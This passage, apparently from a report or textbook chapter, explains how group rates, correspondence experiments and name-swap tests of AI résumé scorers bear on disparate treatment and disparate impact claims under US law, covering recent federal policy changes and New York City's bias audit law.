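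A strict "no harm" constraint has the opposite weakness, because it can protect an unfair advantage. Someone has to do the dangerous jobs in Lundberg's study, so sharing them more equally would slightly raise the risk for White workers while lowering it for Black workers. The constraint would forbid this even though it is redistribution rather than levelling down, since Black workers would gain. An institution that considers the existing division of risks unfair would have to relax the constraint and decide how large a loss to accept for the group that now has the safer jobs.

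## When a causal claim about discrimination is still needed

A city can narrow a gap in exam rates without showing that anyone discriminated, but a rejected job applicant who sues an employer for discrimination can rarely prove the claim with only a difference between two groups' rates.

Suppose an employer interviews 30 percent of its White applicants and 20 percent of its Black applicants, and the two groups are equally well qualified. It rejects 80 of every 100 Black applicants. If race never worked in a Black applicant's favour, 10 of those 80 would have got an interview had the employer taken them to be White, and it would have rejected the other 70 anyway. The 10 can't be identified from the rates, so for any one of the 80, the chance that race made the difference is 10 in 80, or 12.5 percent.

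If race helped some Black applicants and hurt others, the chance could be higher. With p_W and p_B as the two interview rates, it lies between

$$\frac{p_W - p_B}{1 - p_B} \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{p_W}{1 - p_B}\right),$$

which here means between 12.5 and 37.5 percent. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so even the higher figure falls short. The applicant needs evidence about their own case, such as a manager's messages or a White applicant with a weaker record who got an interview. A huge gap would be different. With rates of 90 and 20 percent, the lower figure is 87.5 percent, though it would then be hard to believe that the two groups of applicants were really alike.

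Rates also can't fully show which decision is at fault. Rates for every stage might show that Black applicants drop out at the interview, but the reason could be one interviewer, the scoring form or a test given the same day. The employer may not be responsible for the gap at all if it comes from a licensing rule the employer has to follow.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. In a *disparate treatment* case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant had a discriminatory intent or motive. In a *disparate impact* case, the plaintiff challenges a practice that harms one group more than others and lacks a legitimate justification, whatever the defendant's motive. Justice Anthony Kennedy contrasted the two in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.*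 (2015).

Disparate treatment involves a counterfactual about the person. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids an employer to act against someone "because of" race or sex. The Supreme Court said in *Bostock*, as quoted by Mossé and colleagues, that judges applying this test must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Judges still have to decide what to hold fixed, and the justices in *Bostock* disagreed about that.

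Group rates can still support a causal claim about discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, accepts that statistical disparities can be one piece of evidence for a "pattern or practice" of intentional discrimination. If a company has promoted none of its 200 Black employees and half of its equally qualified White ones, a court can infer a discriminatory motive without identifying which Black employees would otherwise have been promoted.

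An employer that tries to avoid one kind of claim can expose itself to the other. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which White candidates had done better than the others, because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. An employer that finds a gap is therefore free to examine the exam, but discarding the results because of who passed is legally risky.

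### Linking a practice to the gap

A Title VII disparate impact case has three steps.

| Step | Who must show it | What they must show | What group rates contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | A particular practice causes a disparity | The size of the disparity, but not its cause |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Very little |
| 3 | Plaintiff | The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparity | The gap under each option, once someone has tried or modelled it |

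A raw gap most often fails at step 1. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most of the cannery workers were not White, while most people in the company's other jobs were. The Supreme Court refused to accept this comparison alone and required them to identify the specific practice responsible, such as a rule about whom the company recruited. Congress overturned another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

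*Inclusive Communities* applied similar reasoning to housing. The federal government gives tax credits to developers of low-income housing, and a Texas agency decided which projects received them. A non-profit group argued that the agency was keeping Dallas segregated by approving too many projects in mostly Black inner-city areas. Excluding housing for the elderly, the agency approved credits from 1999 to 2008 for 49.7 percent of proposed units in areas less than 10 percent White, compared with 37.4 percent in areas at least 90 percent White. In the city of Dallas, 92 percent of the units with credits were in areas where fewer than half the residents were White.

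The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But it added that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail if the plaintiff can't point to a defendant's policy that causes the disparity. This was difficult in the Dallas case because federal law itself favours tax credits for housing in low-income areas. As a hypothetical example, if any agency following the federal rules would have produced 10 points of the 12.3-point difference, the Texas agency's own choices would account for only 2.3.

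The causal claim at this step is that the practice widens the gap, and the plaintiff has to show that the gap is larger with the practice than without it. As with the calculus teachers in New York, nobody's race changes in the comparison. The same applicants go through two different selection rules. A plaintiff can study this by comparing results before and after a rule changed or by running old applications through both versions. In a disparate treatment case, the judge instead asks how the same rule would have treated an applicant if that applicant had been of another race.

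The Court also said it's hard to say in general whether building low-income housing in a poor inner-city neighbourhood instead of a suburb helps or harms racial minorities. New housing may revive the neighbourhood, or it may keep poor families away from better schools. So even proving that a policy caused a difference in rates doesn't show which group the policy harmed.

Step 2 requires different evidence. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), the former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, describes the question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Answering it requires records of how people with different scores later performed.

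### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, review pending ones and begin repealing the relevant regulations. It also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws.

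A claim under this doctrine fails at the first step if it shows only a difference in outcomes, and a good business reason defeats it at the second. The order therefore describes this liability poorly when it calls it a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination that can arise from any difference in outcomes. The order's underlying worry about racial quotas is more substantial. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* also feared that, without safeguards, organisations would adopt quotas to avoid being sued.

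Agencies have since carried out much of the order:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.
- The Transportation Department rescinded similar regulations in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
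- The Education Department followed in July. It will treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- By August the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims too, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
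- In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

In December 2026, the EEOC approved the withdrawal of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule and voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of employers' workers. It had used these data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Ending the data collection also affects disparate treatment cases, because suspicious patterns in the data were one way the EEOC decided which employers to investigate.

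The fullest legal argument for the new policy is the Office of Legal Counsel opinion, issued in June 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional because it made employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, which pushed them to make decisions based on race. The opinion treats disparate impact only as a tool for detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and common requirements, including high school diplomas, would be presumed job-related. The plaintiff would have to show a specific causal link from the start and prove that an alternative works just as well.

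This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the risk of such intent was at least serious, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited one part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. That decision was about voting, and the courts will have to decide whether it applies to employment.

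Title VII still contains the three steps. The opinion does not amend the statute or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that relied on it and stopped checking its hiring tests could still lose a lawsuit. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Opponents are also fighting the changes in court, and a civil rights group has filed the second lawsuit against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cuts to its lending rules, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

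### Experiments that vary a name

A correspondence experiment is usually the best evidence of whether employers treat applicants differently because of race. Researchers write realistic applications, randomly assign them names associated with different racial groups, send them to real employers and count the replies. Random assignment makes the groups of applications alike on average in everything but the name, so a difference in replies beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the name, although people dispute how much of race a name captures.

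In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, applications with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Mossé and colleagues note that, in the experiment, a better résumé also helped applicants with White-sounding names more. Advice to get more qualifications would therefore have helped them more too.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters describe a far larger experiment, in which they sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by an average of 2.1 percentage points.

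The experiment was large enough to compare individual companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives to 5 percent. They found no clear average difference between men and women, partly because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

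Hiring rates alone could not have identified these companies, because a company with few Black employees may get few Black applicants or may operate where few Black people live. The experiment removes those explanations by giving every company the same kinds of applicant. It can't settle an individual's claim, though, because a real applicant to one of the 23 companies might have been rejected whatever their name.

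The design records only whether an employer got in touch, so it misses discrimination in interviews, offers and pay. It covers advertised jobs that a stranger can apply for, but not jobs filled through friends and relatives. It also makes the applicants artificially equal. If Black teenagers in a city have less access to the training that employers want, the experiment won't detect this, because it gives every fictitious applicant the same training.

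### Name swaps on language models

Many employers now use AI systems to score applications, and these systems are much easier to test than people. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues randomly assigned the applicants' apparent race and sex on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, then had five models score them. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which newer models have since replaced.

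The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but Black men lower scores than comparable White men. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. A comparison of Black and White applicants that ignored sex would have combined a penalty for Black men with an advantage for Black women.

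An employer's hiring figures would not isolate this effect, because applicants differ in many other ways and a person usually makes the final choice. The experiment doesn't establish what happens to real applicants either, since a recruiter may overrule the scores and an employer may use other instructions or remove the names first. Results for one model also may not hold for its successor, so a company has to test the system it uses.

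### Two tools on which the methods disagree

Removing names from applications guarantees that a tool will pass a name-swap test, but not that outcomes will be equal. Two hypothetical tools select applicants for interview, and both favour people who hold a training certificate. The first never reads names, while the second marks down applications with Black-sounding names. In this example, all the Black applicants and none of the White applicants have such names.

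| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with the certificate | 60% | 30% |
| Black applicants with the certificate | 30% | 60% |
| Selected, White name, with certificate | 50% | 50% |
| Selected, White name, without certificate | 10% | 10% |
| Selected, Black name, with certificate | 50% | 34% |
| Selected, Black name, without certificate | 10% | 4% |
| All White applicants selected | 34% | 22% |
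| All Black applicants selected | 22% | 22% |

Tool 1 selects White applicants at a rate 12 points higher than Black applicants, but changing the name on an application never changes the result. Tool 2 selects both groups at the same rate, but an applicant with the certificate loses 16 points for having a Black name, and one without it loses 6. Someone who only compared selection rates or only changed names would find no problem with one of the tools.

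A plaintiff challenging Tool 1 would bring a disparate impact claim. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. If the employer ignored the certificate and chose 56 people for interview at random, the expected rate for both groups would be 28 percent, so the certificate requirement causes the whole 12-point gap. The employer would then have to justify it. If past employees without the certificate did the job just as well, the requirement looks like the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. If they did much worse, the employer has a good defence. The plaintiff could still win by showing that an alternative, such as a short practical test, would find equally good workers while selecting 30 percent of White applicants and 26 percent of Black applicants. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the employer could probably justify the certificate with much weaker evidence.

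The natural claim for Tool 2 is disparate treatment. The equal totals are no defence, because the Black applicants were better qualified by the employer's own standard and should have had the higher rate.

In 2019 the US housing department proposed protecting some housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they did not rely on protected attributes or close substitutes for them and predicted something valid, such as credit risk. Xiang objects in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that removing such inputs does little to prevent bias, and that the requirement to predict something valid is trivial to meet unless the rule sets a minimum accuracy. A similar rule for hiring might well have protected Tool 1, since a certificate held by 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other is not a close substitute for race. The department dropped the provision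 from its final rule in 2020.

Xiang also notes that companies often avoid collecting data on race because they fear that using it will make them liable for discrimination. Without that data, they cannot calculate the rates needed to find such problems.

### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

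An audit of Tool 1 would report a ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants. An audit of Tool 2 would report 1.00, and the law doesn't require a name-swap test. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.65 and keep using Tool 1. That figure might help a plaintiff at the first step of a lawsuit, though. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data.

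Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

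Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

### Combining rates and experiments

The choice of method depends mainly on who has to act. A regulator that oversees thousands of employers can start with group rates and then investigate the largest unexplained gaps. Group rates cover real applicants and cost little once employers report them. A researcher who suspects that employers react to race itself should run an experiment, even where rates are equal. An employer that wants to reduce a gap needs to know which of its requirements produces it, and can test a requirement by changing it.

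With an automated tool, an auditor can combine the methods by running real applications through it twice, once as submitted and once with the names changed. Let p_B′ be the rate at which the tool selects the Black applicants' own applications when they carry White names. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$p_W - p_B = \underbrace{(p_B' - p_B)}_{\text{response to names}} + \underbrace{(p_W - p_B')}_{\text{rest of the application}}.$$

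For Tool 1 the split is 12 = 0 + 12, and for Tool 2 it is 0 = 12 − 12. The first part of each split is evidence for a disparate treatment claim. The second part raises the questions in a disparate impact case, such as whether the certificate is necessary. Using real applications also avoids the problem of artificially equal applicants.

The split depends on whose applications the auditor changes. If the auditor instead put Black names on the White applicants' applications, Tool 2 would select 13 percent of them, down from 22. This response is 9 points rather than 12 because fewer White applicants hold the certificate and the penalty is larger for those who do. Changing the name also leaves in place other details that may signal race, such as a historically Black university, so their influence counts towards the second part.

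Researchers testing human managers have to send different versions of a file to different people, so they can estimate only an average. Neither part of the split includes people who never applied. If word of the job spreads mainly among current employees' friends, the employer has to compare its applicants with the qualified people living nearby to find out who isn't applying.
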